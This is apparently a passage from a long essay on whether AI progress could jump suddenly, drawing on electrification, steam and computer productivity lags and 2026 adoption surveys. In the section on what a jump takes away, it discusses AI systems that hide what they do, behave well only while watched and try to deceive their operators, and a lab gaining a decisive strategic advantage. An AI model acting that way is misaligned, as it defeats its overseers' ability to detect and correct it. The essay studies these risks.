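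Another participant replied that the slightly earlier AI must come either before the key insight or after it. If it comes before, it cannot exploit the surplus. If it comes after, it already has the discontinuous advantage. The reply is logically sound if the insight cannot be divided, but that is the point in dispute. Most people use a new method badly at first. They choose poor settings, train too small a model, and discover the important refinements over the following year or two. In that case, most of the value comes after the initial insight.

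A commenter on *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, a 2025 essay that reopened the dispute, expects even a wholly new approach to work first on an enormous cluster. ("Foom" is slang for very rapid AI self-improvement.) The commenter thinks that more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, somebody with far more chips would train a system able to automate big chunks of AI research. If this is right, a large stock of hardware partly works against a jump. Well-funded labs can use it to get something useful out of a half-understood method, so a weaker version of the new AI appears sooner.

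Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, assumes a strong form of the same idea. In the model, some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had a few years to experiment with it. That amount is highly uncertain and very large compared with the biggest training runs of the time. Under this assumption, no new algorithm is strictly necessary. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, and many small improvements can do this as well as one big one. The model will not persuade anyone who thinks the methods of 2020 would never have produced AGI at any scale, because it assumes they could have.

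#### Methods that only win at scale

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, reviews specific stories about how a discontinuity could arise. It finds most of them unlikely and considers threshold effects the most plausible. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. This gives no benefit with small models but begins to help past a certain size. However, the threshold is only the point where the new technique overtakes the old one, so anyone who uses the better technique at each size will see performance improve smoothly.

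That is true as long as somebody tries the new technique near the crossover. If nobody does, its advantage builds up unnoticed. Suppose a new method equals the old one in runs of 10²⁴ operations, and its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in scale beyond that. A lab that first tries it at 10²⁶ operations gets a fourfold gain all at once, equal to about nine months of progress on a trend of sixfold per year. If the advantage instead grew tenfold with each tenfold increase in scale, the gain would be a hundredfold, or about 2.6 years of progress. Both growth rates are invented, but they illustrate how quickly a method's advantage would have to grow with scale, and how long people would have to overlook it, to produce a jump of several years.

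The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, one of AI Impacts' ten events, happened in much this way. Aeroplanes had been improving for years and were already faster than ships, but none could fly far enough to cross the ocean, so ocean liners still held the record for the fastest crossing. In 1919 two British airmen made the trip in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, and the transatlantic record suddenly reflected sixteen years of ordinary progress in aviation. AI Impacts measures the jump as 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Someone who had plotted the range of aeroplanes could have predicted it.

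*International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes sudden, large and broad improvements in AI algorithms as rare but impossible to rule out, and describes the evidence as thin. It also notes that some innovations have a stronger effect at large scale, which makes them hard to spot in small experiments. That makes a late and surprising discovery more likely. But according to the same report, developers must adapt a new algorithm to their hardware and fit it into existing software before they can use it at scale. This counts against premise 3, at least in the version where the jump takes days.

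So Premise 2 looks weak for any method that many well-funded teams are already developing, because worse versions will be in use long before the best one. It looks much stronger for a neglected method whose advantage appears only at a scale nobody has yet funded. At recent growth rates, a ten-year jump by either route would still require a gain by a factor of tens of millions. A jump of one to three years is far easier to imagine.

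Even then, premise 4 could be false. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "persistent bottleneck" position, in which fundamental constraints limit progress no matter how much research AI does. Someone who holds this position can accept that a brilliant new algorithm could be found and still expect the need for data or slow experiments to delay the next system.

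### What a jump takes away

Premise 5 can look too obvious to need defending. But the reasons for it are separate, and they are not equally good.

A jump would leave less time for safety research. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese guesses that a superintelligent AI built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. He also guesses that each further year of work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, would lower the risk by about one percentage point. By those estimates, a 3.9-year jump would raise the risk by about four points. McAleese stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, and the risk probably wouldn't fall at a constant rate. He argues that safety research becomes more useful as powerful AI gets closer, because researchers can be more confident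 that they are studying the right kind of system. A jump would therefore remove the last and most valuable years of research. If a new algorithm caused the jump, some of the earlier safety research might also apply to a design that nobody uses any more.

A jump also leaves people without experience of weaker systems. In Christiano's scenario, powerful AI arrives after the world has spent years dealing with somewhat weaker AI. People will have seen the weaker systems fail, and policymakers will have had time to understand them.

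Yudkowsky doubted that this experience would help much. He pointed out that governments had plenty of warning during the Covid pandemic and still acted at their usual pace. He also expected weaker systems to be misleading. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it misbehaving. Its good record is poor evidence about an AI that can hide everything and so doesn't have that reason.

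These objections are serious, and the second is the more worrying, but they reduce the value of a gradual approach without making a jump any better. If systems improve in many small steps, some of them will probably try to deceive their operators before they are good at it, and get caught. A jump past that stage removes the chance of catching them. It also gives governments no warning to act on, though they may well waste any warning they get.

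The loss of rival developers is harder to judge. AI Impacts lists one party gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to overpower everybody else, as a possible consequence of a discontinuity. A lab that found a thousandfold better algorithm and kept it secret would be nearly four years ahead of competitors who continued on a trend of sixfold improvement per year. Nobody outside the lab would have comparable systems with which to compete or check its claims. If the algorithm leaked, every owner of a large cluster could use it, and the number of groups able to build dangerous systems would rise suddenly.

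It is less clear that several evenly matched developers are safer. A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that careful developers usually have to give up some capability for safety. In a gradual takeoff, their AI must also compete with less careful systems already in use. In a sudden one, a careful developer who got there first might only need enough capability to stop the others. It is optimistic to expect the careful developer to be first, but this possibility means a jump is not worse in every respect.

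*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a case in which capability rises quickly inside a lab but its use spreads slowly, so outsiders have little visibility into the gains until the lab decides to deploy them. Such a jump could be over before the public had any way to notice it. Christiano's test, which is based on world output, would not detect it. Yudkowsky expected this, since he thought regulation and habit would keep the economy on its old path until some AI could act without anybody's permission.

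The discussion so far compares a jump with the same progress spread over a longer time, but the real alternative to a jump may also be fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that many of Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments for a sudden takeoff support a fast but continuous one equally well. This is easy to miss because writers use "slow" differently. Bostrom reserved it for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord also use it for one lasting years. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* weakly expects smooth progress to bring powerful AI at an earlier date than a jump would. One reason to expect this is that each improved system can help build the next.

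Davidson's model describes AI progress that is fast but smooth. It includes no sudden breakthrough, and its central estimate, from 2023, is that AI would go in about three years from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them.

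## Electrification: forty years from power station to productivity

The overhang argument assumes that people can quickly put a new method to work. American factory owners took about forty years to do this with electric power. Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to run machinery the next year. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

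The Stanford economist Paul David made the case famous in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, he used the case to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. Most of the engineering detail comes from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), which draws on trade journals and engineers' debates at technical meetings.

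### How a factory got its power

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter countershafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. Other belts ran between floors through holes that could also spread a fire. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were working, and the shafting alone used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a main shaft broke down, a whole room stopped, and sometimes the entire factory.

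At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. In 1895, a single motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The motor let the mill use power from a dam upriver. A former employee told Devine that a shoe factory in Maine kept the same arrangement of motor, shafts and belts until 1962.

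The next step was group drive, in which each group of related machines had its own motor and a short line shaft. Workers could stop a group they didn't need, and a breakdown stopped only that group. At General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, an early example, 43 motors turned 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. The groups could also face in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a shape that would have been very awkward with one continuous system of shafts and belts.

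Unit drive gives every machine its own motor and does away with the shafting. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines, because the separate motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of a shared one. Each motor had to cover its own machine's maximum load, whereas a shared motor only had to cover the group's average load plus a margin, since the machines rarely all drew full power at once.

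Energy savings were a poor reason to pay for the motors. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so this saved at most about 0.75% of the total. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times the power of shafts and belts.

### The gain from redesigning the plant

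He wanted the other changes that electric drive made possible. Without shafting, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled a shorter distance. Overhead cranes could reach every part of the floor because belts no longer blocked them. Workers could carry portable tools to a large workpiece instead of moving the workpiece to a machine. If a motor failed, only one machine stopped. A firm could also add a department without rehanging shafts or halting production.

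Factory buildings could also be lighter and cheaper, because their roofs and walls no longer had to support tons of turning metal. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, stress the single-storey factory, where materials could flow in a line, faster and more reliably than before. These changes saved capital, because the same machines in a cheaper building produced more goods.

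In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports on switching to electric drive. They often reported that output had risen by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. Firms whose conversions went badly were presumably less keen to report them, so 20 to 30% is better read as what a good conversion could achieve than as an average.

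National figures also suggest that replacing steam power with electricity was not enough by itself. Devine gives the share of factory drive that came from electric motors, and productivity indexes with 1879 set to 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
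| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919 electricity went from a curiosity to the main source of factory power, while output per unit of capital fell by 30%. Over the next decade electricity's share rose by another 25 percentage points, and output per unit of capital rose by half. The share of electric power does not distinguish motors that turned old line shafts from motors built into new machines (unit drive). No one collected comprehensive figures on group and unit drive, but the technical literature indicates that unit drive became more common than group drive only after the First World War.

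### Why it took so long

Most of the delay was the time needed to reorganise factories rather than to find the idea, since unit drive was known for roughly a quarter of a century before it became normal practice. Engineers were debating it by 1895, and by 1904 most observers expected nearly all large tools to use it eventually. Yet in 1926 an engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many uses.

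David and Wright attribute the slow adoption of electric power in factories before the 1920s largely to the fact that it did not pay to replace old factories that still worked. In an invented example, an old mill makes cloth for $90 a bale in wages, materials and repairs. A new electric mill would do it for $75, plus $20 a bale to pay for the building and machines. The old building costs its owner nothing more, so keeping the old mill is $5 a bale cheaper. A newcomer has to pay for a building either way and will choose the electric design. Even a clearly better technology may therefore spread only as fast as firms build new plants or wear out old ones.

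Many owners added motors to old plants, but then they had money tied up in both power systems and got few of the benefits of a new layout. Devine found that electric utilities sold power much more easily to firms putting up new buildings than to firms that already generated their own.

Cheap electricity from utilities was also slow to arrive. The early stations supplied direct current, which was expensive in large amounts, and big steam engines were fairly efficient, so large factories had little reason to buy electricity. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity the factories generated themselves. By 1919, 57% ran on electricity from utilities. Alternating current had made it economical to send power over long distances, and steam turbines had made large power stations much cheaper per unit of output.

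Politics mattered as well as engineering. The prices that state-regulated regional utilities charged their customers fell substantially in real terms only after 1914 to 1917. David and Wright link this partly to changes that largely freed utilities from regulation by town and city governments, which let holding companies raise money for regional networks. An engineer in 1890 could hardly have predicted these changes. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David stresses that such transitions are path-dependent, meaning they depend on earlier choices and chance events as well as on how good the technology is.

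The machines were another obstacle because toolmakers had always built them to run from a belt and pulley. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range to unit drive, and as late as 1928 a textbook described building the motor into the tool as merely a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheap and simple but could not easily change speed, so they were unsuitable for general-purpose machines. This mattered less as factories moved to specialised machines that did one job at nearly constant speed.

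Finally, few people knew how to use electric drive well, so installing a motor did not guarantee the gains. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering and installation for free. Sarah Sheridan, who ran its sales department, used engineers to sell a complete service that included help with raising output. Atkeson and Kehoe's *The Transition to a New Economy after the Second Industrial Revolution* describes historians' usual explanation for the delay as slow spread between plants combined with continued learning inside each plant after adoption. If that is right, even a factory that converted early would have taken years to get the full benefit.

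### The surge of the 1920s

Total factor productivity (TFP) in American manufacturing grew less than 1% a year for about three decades, then more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright estimate that it rose 76% over that decade, compared with 22% in the private economy as a whole and 14% in farming.

The gain was also unusually widespread. David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in the 1920s in 13 of 14 major manufacturing groups. The exception, transportation equipment, had little room to speed up because its productivity had already grown exceptionally fast in the 1910s. This pattern matches what the economist Arnold Harberger called yeast-like growth, which raises productivity evenly. In the American economy of the 1970s and 1980s, Harberger instead found mushroom-like growth, which appears in unpredictable places.

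Capital followed the same pattern. Capital per unit of output rose in all 17 major industry groups between 1899 and 1909, and in 12 of them between 1909 and 1919. In the 1920s it fell in all but two of the 17. It fell most in the industries that electrified most, and this link grew stronger over the decade, as one would expect if new factory designs were saving capital.

The size of the gain is a little uncertain. David and Wright also report growth of 5.3% a year for the decade, which compounds to 68% over ten years, while a gain of 76% requires about 5.8% a year. As a rough check, Devine's index numbers show that manufacturing output rose by 64% between 1919 and 1929, while hours worked fell by 5% and capital rose by 8%. Since the total of labour and capital barely changed, TFP must have risen by about 65%. So 76% is at the high end, but the surge was very large by any of these measures.

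### A jump, or a faster climb?

By the same conversion as for algorithmic gains, a 76% gain on an earlier trend of 1% a year is worth

ln(1.76) / ln(1.01) ≈ 57 years

The gain took ten years, so by 1929 manufacturing was about 47 years ahead of its old trend. AI Impacts would call a lead of that size moderate.

The answer depends heavily on which earlier trend is used, though. American manufacturing TFP grew by about 0.7% a year between 1889 and 1909, and at that rate the 76% gain equals 81 years of growth. Between 1909 and 1919, TFP grew by only about 0.2% a year, and at that rate the gain equals more than 280 years of growth, which would make the lead large. But that decade included a world war, and slower earlier growth makes any recovery look more dramatic.

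It is harder to call the growth abrupt. If it was spread evenly over the 1920s, each year brought about five years of progress at the old 1% rate and put manufacturing roughly four more years ahead of trend, so no single year would reach even the ten-year threshold. Progress was faster for a decade, which looks like a jump only if the only data are from the decade's endpoints. David and Wright call it a "remarkable discontinuity", but they were comparing decades and had no annual TFP figures.

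A firm that opened a new plant with unit drive could have raised its output by a fifth or more within months. But thousands of firms replaced their old plants slowly and in different years, which delayed the surge in national productivity and made it gradual once it came.

Japan's record suggests that part of the American surge was growth that had been held back. In Ryoshin Minami's estimates, which David and Wright use, TFP in Japanese manufacturing grew by 2.2% a year from 1908 to 1920, 4.3% in the 1920s and 2.2% from 1930 to 1938. The American rates over similar periods were 0.2%, 5.3% and just under 2%. Average growth over the three decades was similar, at about 2.9% in Japan and 2.5% in the United States, but American growth was much more concentrated in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that the First World War may have delayed investment in unit drive, leaving American firms with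 more to catch up on in the 1920s. This most resembles a pause overhang, and firms took most of a decade to catch up.

The comparison depends on Minami's figures. Earlier estimates by two other economists show Japanese manufacturing productivity growing more slowly in the 1920s than in the years before and after. David and Wright prefer Minami's figures because he adjusted for changes in working hours and in how intensively firms used their capital. That is a sensible reason, but they also expected productivity to follow electrification, as it does in his figures.

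### Was it electricity?

Redesigned plants alone probably cannot account for the whole surge. If every factory in the country had converted during the 1920s and each had gained the 30% in Crocker's reports, that would explain a little under half of a 76% gain, measured in logarithms so that growth rates add up. But many factories had converted before 1919, and others still had not by 1929. Purpose-built plants may have gained more than 30%, but other causes would still have to explain much of the surge.

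David and Wright think the most important of these was the labour market. More than a million Europeans a year had emigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war stopped that flow, and laws in 1921 and 1924 then closed it off for good. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often.

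David and Wright argue that these changes and electrification reinforced each other. Reliable, long-serving workers were worth more in a fast, tightly connected plant because breakdowns and mistakes cost more there. Unit drive also gave individual workers more control over their machines. Across industries in the 1920s, output per worker and output per unit of capital rose together. This fits a reorganisation better than firms simply replacing expensive workers with machinery, which should have raised output per worker most where output per unit of capital rose least.

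A third influence was the investment boom of the 1920s, which gave firms the money and confidence to build new plants. Its effect is hard to separate from that of electricity, because firms got the benefits of unit drive through new plants. Other innovations also spread in these years, including the moving assembly line, which Henry Ford openly promoted. The assembly line was a separate idea from electrification, although electric power suited it well.

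Comparing Britain with the United States helps to test the wage explanation. Between 1913 and 1924 the cost of industrial labour rose at almost the same rate in both countries, about 4.5% a year after adjusting for prices. Yet British manufacturing TFP growth rose only from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, far short of the American surge, so expensive labour was not enough to cause such a surge. David and Wright think that American firms had more experience coping with high wages, and that American high schools were producing workers whom factories could easily train, while Britain let its old apprenticeship system decline without replacing it.

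In other ways the British figures look like a milder version of the American ones. Capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group between 1924 and 1937, after rising for decades. The timing also fits the expansion of the power supply. Parliament set up a national electricity board in 1926, builders put up most of the grid between 1929 and 1933, and British productivity grew faster after 1929 than before. David and Wright conclude that follower countries can adopt a mature technology without repeating the leader's mistakes. They add that by the end of the 1930s electric power had spread about as far in British manufacturing as in American.

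Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, dispute that last claim and much else. They measured electricity use per factory worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. For most of the interwar period, an American worker used about three times as much as a European one, and by the mid-1930s the other four countries had reached roughly the American level of 1920. One reason was price, since British manufacturers paid about 50% more per unit of electricity than American ones.

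The two sides are partly measuring different things. British firms may have matched American ones in the share of machinery run on electricity while using much less electric machinery per worker. Ristuccia and Solomou's measure seems more relevant for explaining output per worker, and it fits the weaker British surge.

Their larger claim is that electricity brought no general "productivity bonus". The strong link between electrification and faster long-run productivity growth in the United States does not hold reliably in the other four countries. Within Britain, they compared 108 manufacturing industries between 1930 and 1935 and found at best a moderate relationship between electricity use and labour productivity. Five years in the middle of a depression is a short period for detecting a benefit that took American factories decades to obtain, so I would put little weight on the British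 comparison and more on the comparison between countries.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, estimated how much electricity contributed to American TFP growth. They first made a better allowance for rising education, which lowers total TFP growth because some apparent gains in efficiency were gains in workers' skills. They then found that in the 1920s, industries that added more electric motor power per hour of labour also had larger accelerations in TFP, though the effect was smaller than earlier work had suggested. Adding these spillovers to the direct gains in the electrical industries, they credit electricity with 0.23 percentage points of the 1.63% yearly TFP growth in the private economy, or about 14%.

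That is strikingly low for a decade in which manufacturing supplied about three quarters of all TFP growth. The method probably understates electricity's role, because it can detect a benefit only if productivity grew faster in industries that added more motors. It would miss gains that were spread about equally across industries, and gains from better factory layouts that didn't require much more motor power. But it could also miss widespread effects of wages and schooling, so this weakness is not evidence that electricity caused the rest of the growth. Bakker and colleagues note that economists have no agreed way to measure such spillovers and that their results should be treated with caution.

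They attribute the American lead to a well-educated workforce, heavy spending on research, strong competition and a readiness to scrap old machinery. The last of these overlaps with the history of the dynamo. If serviceable old plants held back electric drive, a country whose firms abandoned them sooner would gain more from the same motors. A statistical method that divides the credit between "electricity" and "willingness to rebuild" would then be separating two things that produced the gain together.

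## Productivity lags with steam, computers and AI at work

Paul David wrote about dynamos because of the productivity paradox, the puzzle that productivity growth slowed while computers spread. It is also known as the Solow paradox, after the economist Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987 that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

### The revival of 1995–2004

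One possible explanation is that businesses didn't yet have many computers. David and Wright cite estimates that in 1979 computers supplied only 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment. The share was 4.9% in 1985, 13.8% in 1990 and 18.4% in 1992. So when Solow made his remark, the economy was about as computerised as American manufacturing had been electrified at the start of the twentieth century.

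Productivity growth did then speed up. Output per hour in American business grew about 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1994, 2.8% from 1995 to 2004, and 1.3% over the following decade, according to Chad Syverson's 2017 study of the slowdown. Ten years of growth at 2.8% raises output per hour by 32%, which would have taken about eighteen and a half years at the earlier rate. The revival therefore put the economy roughly eight and a half years ahead of trend, just short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity, while factories in the 1920s gained several times as much.

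Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the US Federal Reserve, estimated in 2000 that information technology accounted for about two thirds of a one-percentage-point rise in productivity growth between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Part of this came from manufacturers making computers more efficiently, and part from firms using more computers, software and communications equipment per worker. Only the gains from using the equipment resemble those from electrifying factories.

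The reason it faded is less clear. John Fernald, also at the Federal Reserve, found that the slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that produced information technology or used it heavily. That suggests that firms had made a large one-off improvement and then run out of easy gains. Other economists blamed weak demand or thought people had expected too much of the technology. Syverson tested whether the slowdown could be explained by value missing from the statistics, such as that of free or fast-improving digital goods, and concluded that the missing value was too small.

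### Hidden investment and the J-curve

The statistics can also mismeasure investment. Statisticians count a firm's purchase of a computer as investment, but when the firm spends a year retraining its staff and rewriting its procedures to make the computer useful, they mostly count only the wages. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) worked out how this affects measured TFP.

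A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom produces $100,000 of goods a year. In years 1 and 2 it moves ten of them from making goods to redesigning the business around a new technology. The firm loses $1 million a year in sales but builds know-how worth the same amount, which then yields 15% a year.

| Year | Sales | Know-how built that year (uncounted) | Measured productivity | True productivity |
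|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00m | none | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | $9.00m | $1m | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | $9.15m | $1m | 91.5 | 100 |
| 3 | $10.30m | none | 103 | 100 |

True productivity never changes, because the know-how counts as output while workers build it and as capital once the firm uses it. Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year and rises by almost 13% in the third, climbing above its starting point, so its graph is roughly J-shaped. If the technology also made the firm truly more efficient, that gain would be in addition to these changes.

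For a whole economy, the error in measured TFP growth is approximately

true growth − measured growth = (q − 1) × s × (g_I − g_K)

where s is the share of output that goes into investment in the new technology, g_I is the growth rate of that investment, and g_K is the growth rate of the accumulated stock. The multiplier q is the market value of each dollar of visible investment together with the hidden spending that goes with it. With a multiplier of 10, a share of 2% and investment growing five percentage points faster than the stock, official figures would understate TFP growth by 9 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.9 percentage points a year. If investment settles down and grows at the same rate as the stock, the error in growth disappears, even if the hidden spending is still very large. This is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no distortion from research and development, which firms have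 funded steadily for decades.

The multiplier is the weak point because its value for computers comes from share prices, which can reflect market power or investor excitement as well as hidden know-how. The earlier work behind it found that each dollar of computer investment was associated with about $12 of stock-market value, with a standard error of about $4.

Revised estimates by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which allow for hidden investment, put American TFP 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. But the correction makes the slowdown after 2004 larger, because firms were building so much uncounted know-how during the boom. In the 2018 draft, official TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017, while adjusted growth fell from 2.53% to 0.85%.

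The hidden investment in software had also not produced gains in the official productivity figures by 2017, more than twenty years after it took off. When the first stage of a J-curve lasts that long, people living through it can't easily tell whether the technology is disappointing or its gains are still to come.

### Steam, and the countries that came later

Steam took even longer to raise productivity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. In a 2004 study, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after Watt's patent.

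Crafts attributes the lag partly to the engines. Early ones burned a lot of coal for the work they did, so water power remained competitive for many uses, and steam realized its potential only when high-pressure engines spread after the middle of the century. The lag therefore included both the time engineers needed to improve the technology and the time users needed to adjust to it. Engineers understood unit drive, by contrast, decades before most factories adopted it.

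Steam's contribution to British productivity growth was modest even at its peak. Crafts found that information technology added more to American productivity growth, even before the mid-1990s, than steam ever did in Britain. He therefore thought the Solow paradox was partly a question of why people had expected so much so soon.

Single-country histories also show little about how long a technology takes to reach the rest of the world. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though this varied widely, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Comin and Hobijn attribute at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in adoption.

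We would expect shorter lags if each new technology can use the networks built for earlier ones. AI reached most of its users over an internet connection they already had. But a technology can arrive without being heavily used. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrived, while falling further behind in how intensively they used it. A shrinking adoption lag is therefore weak evidence that productivity gains will also come sooner.

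### Is the dynamo a good guide to computers?

Jack Triplett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, disputed David's comparison in 1999 because the prices had behaved differently. Factories switched to purchased electricity in large numbers once it became cheap, decades after the first power stations, whereas the price of computing power had fallen steeply since the 1950s. If a high price had been the main obstacle to electric power, computers should have raised productivity much earlier.

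Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 2000 that computers were a lesser invention than electricity. He said their most valuable uses came early, and further gains in power were worth less and less because people have limited time to spend at a screen. He found little sign of a lasting revival in productivity growth in the late 1990s outside the manufacture of durable goods, which includes computers.

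By then, there were three competing explanations of the productivity paradox: statisticians were missing output, people had expected too much from computers, or firms needed time to learn and to invent what they needed to use computers productively. David (1999), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and The Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, argued that the three are compatible because a transition to a general-purpose technology is likely to produce them all at once. New products enter official price indexes in a way that overstates inflation and so understates real output, and the national accounts omit much of what firms spend on learning. The first popular form of the technology also may not be the one that saves the most work.

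The personal computer is David's main example of the last effect. In the 1970s many offices bought machines built for a single task, such as word processing. In the mid-1980s the general-purpose personal computer replaced them because it was more flexible and easy to upgrade. David and Wright argue that this delayed the reorganisation of office work. People produced more reports, and better-looking ones, while many expensive machines did little more than replace the simple terminals that connected staff to a central computer. David and Wright compare this to group drive in the early electrified factories. Some improvements also went uncounted, such as being able to book a flight by telephone at any hour.

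This is a good reply to anyone who insists on a single cause, but it also makes the theory rather hard to refute, because weak productivity figures fit all three effects and a later surge would fit the theory too. David and Wright were more careful than many who have since used their analogy. They thought the history showed that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge had to come or would follow the dynamo's timetable.

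### AI in American workplaces in 2026

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the survey question. The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. When it first asked about AI, in September 2023, 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and by late 2025 the figure was about 10%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%, a change as large as that from two years of adoption.

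On the broader question, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the latest six surveys and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% for those with five to nine. There may be another break in the series, because an executive order has led the questionnaire to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of AI since 19 October 2026.

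Other counts are much higher. More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That series appears to draw on payments made through Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers are probably keener on new software than the average employer. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI.

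Surveys of workers give a better idea of how intensively people use AI. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a study by Gallup and two other organisations in which 28% of American employees said they used AI at least weekly. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they spent less time searching and writing than before, but most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort. These effects seem much like those of early personal computers.

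In May 2026, 45.2% of employed US adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for work, and it took up 6.3% of all working hours, according to the GenAI Adoption Tracker, a national survey (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). The tracker also estimates that it saved 2.2% of hours. For an average worker on a 40-hour week, that is about two and a half hours of use and 53 minutes saved.

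If all of the saved time went into extra output, labour productivity would rise by a little over 2%. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, that is about 0.6% a year, roughly half the size of the acceleration that began in 1995. This would be a respectable effect for such a young technology. But the estimate relies on workers' own reports of the time they save, and some of that time surely goes into longer documents or breaks.

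In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over the next three. Two thirds of them used AI regularly, but on average for only 1.5 hours a week. In the Census survey, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their number of employees, and the rest were almost evenly split between increases and cuts.

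Hidden investment, as in the J-curve, could be making productivity look worse than it is. Before ChatGPT's release, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hidden investment in AI had a small but growing effect on the official figures. But executives who use AI for 1.5 hours a week have probably not begun to redesign their firms around it.

Saving a lot of time on one task can raise total output only slightly if the other tasks take as long as before. Software is a good example because programmers adopted AI early.

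Suppose, with invented figures, that writing code is a third of the work behind a release and that AI makes that part three times as fast. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

1 / (2/3 + 1/9) ≈ 1.29

So coding three times as fast yields only 29% more releases. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 50% until the remaining work, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing, also sped up. The calculation treats every release as the same size, which is unrealistic because some programmers may use the saved time to make each release better.

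### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, based a general theory on lags like these in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish four stages: researchers first improve methods, then companies turn the methods into products, then individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides from a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the first two stages with language models and an AI code editor. A sudden breakthrough in methods need not make organisations and laws adapt faster.

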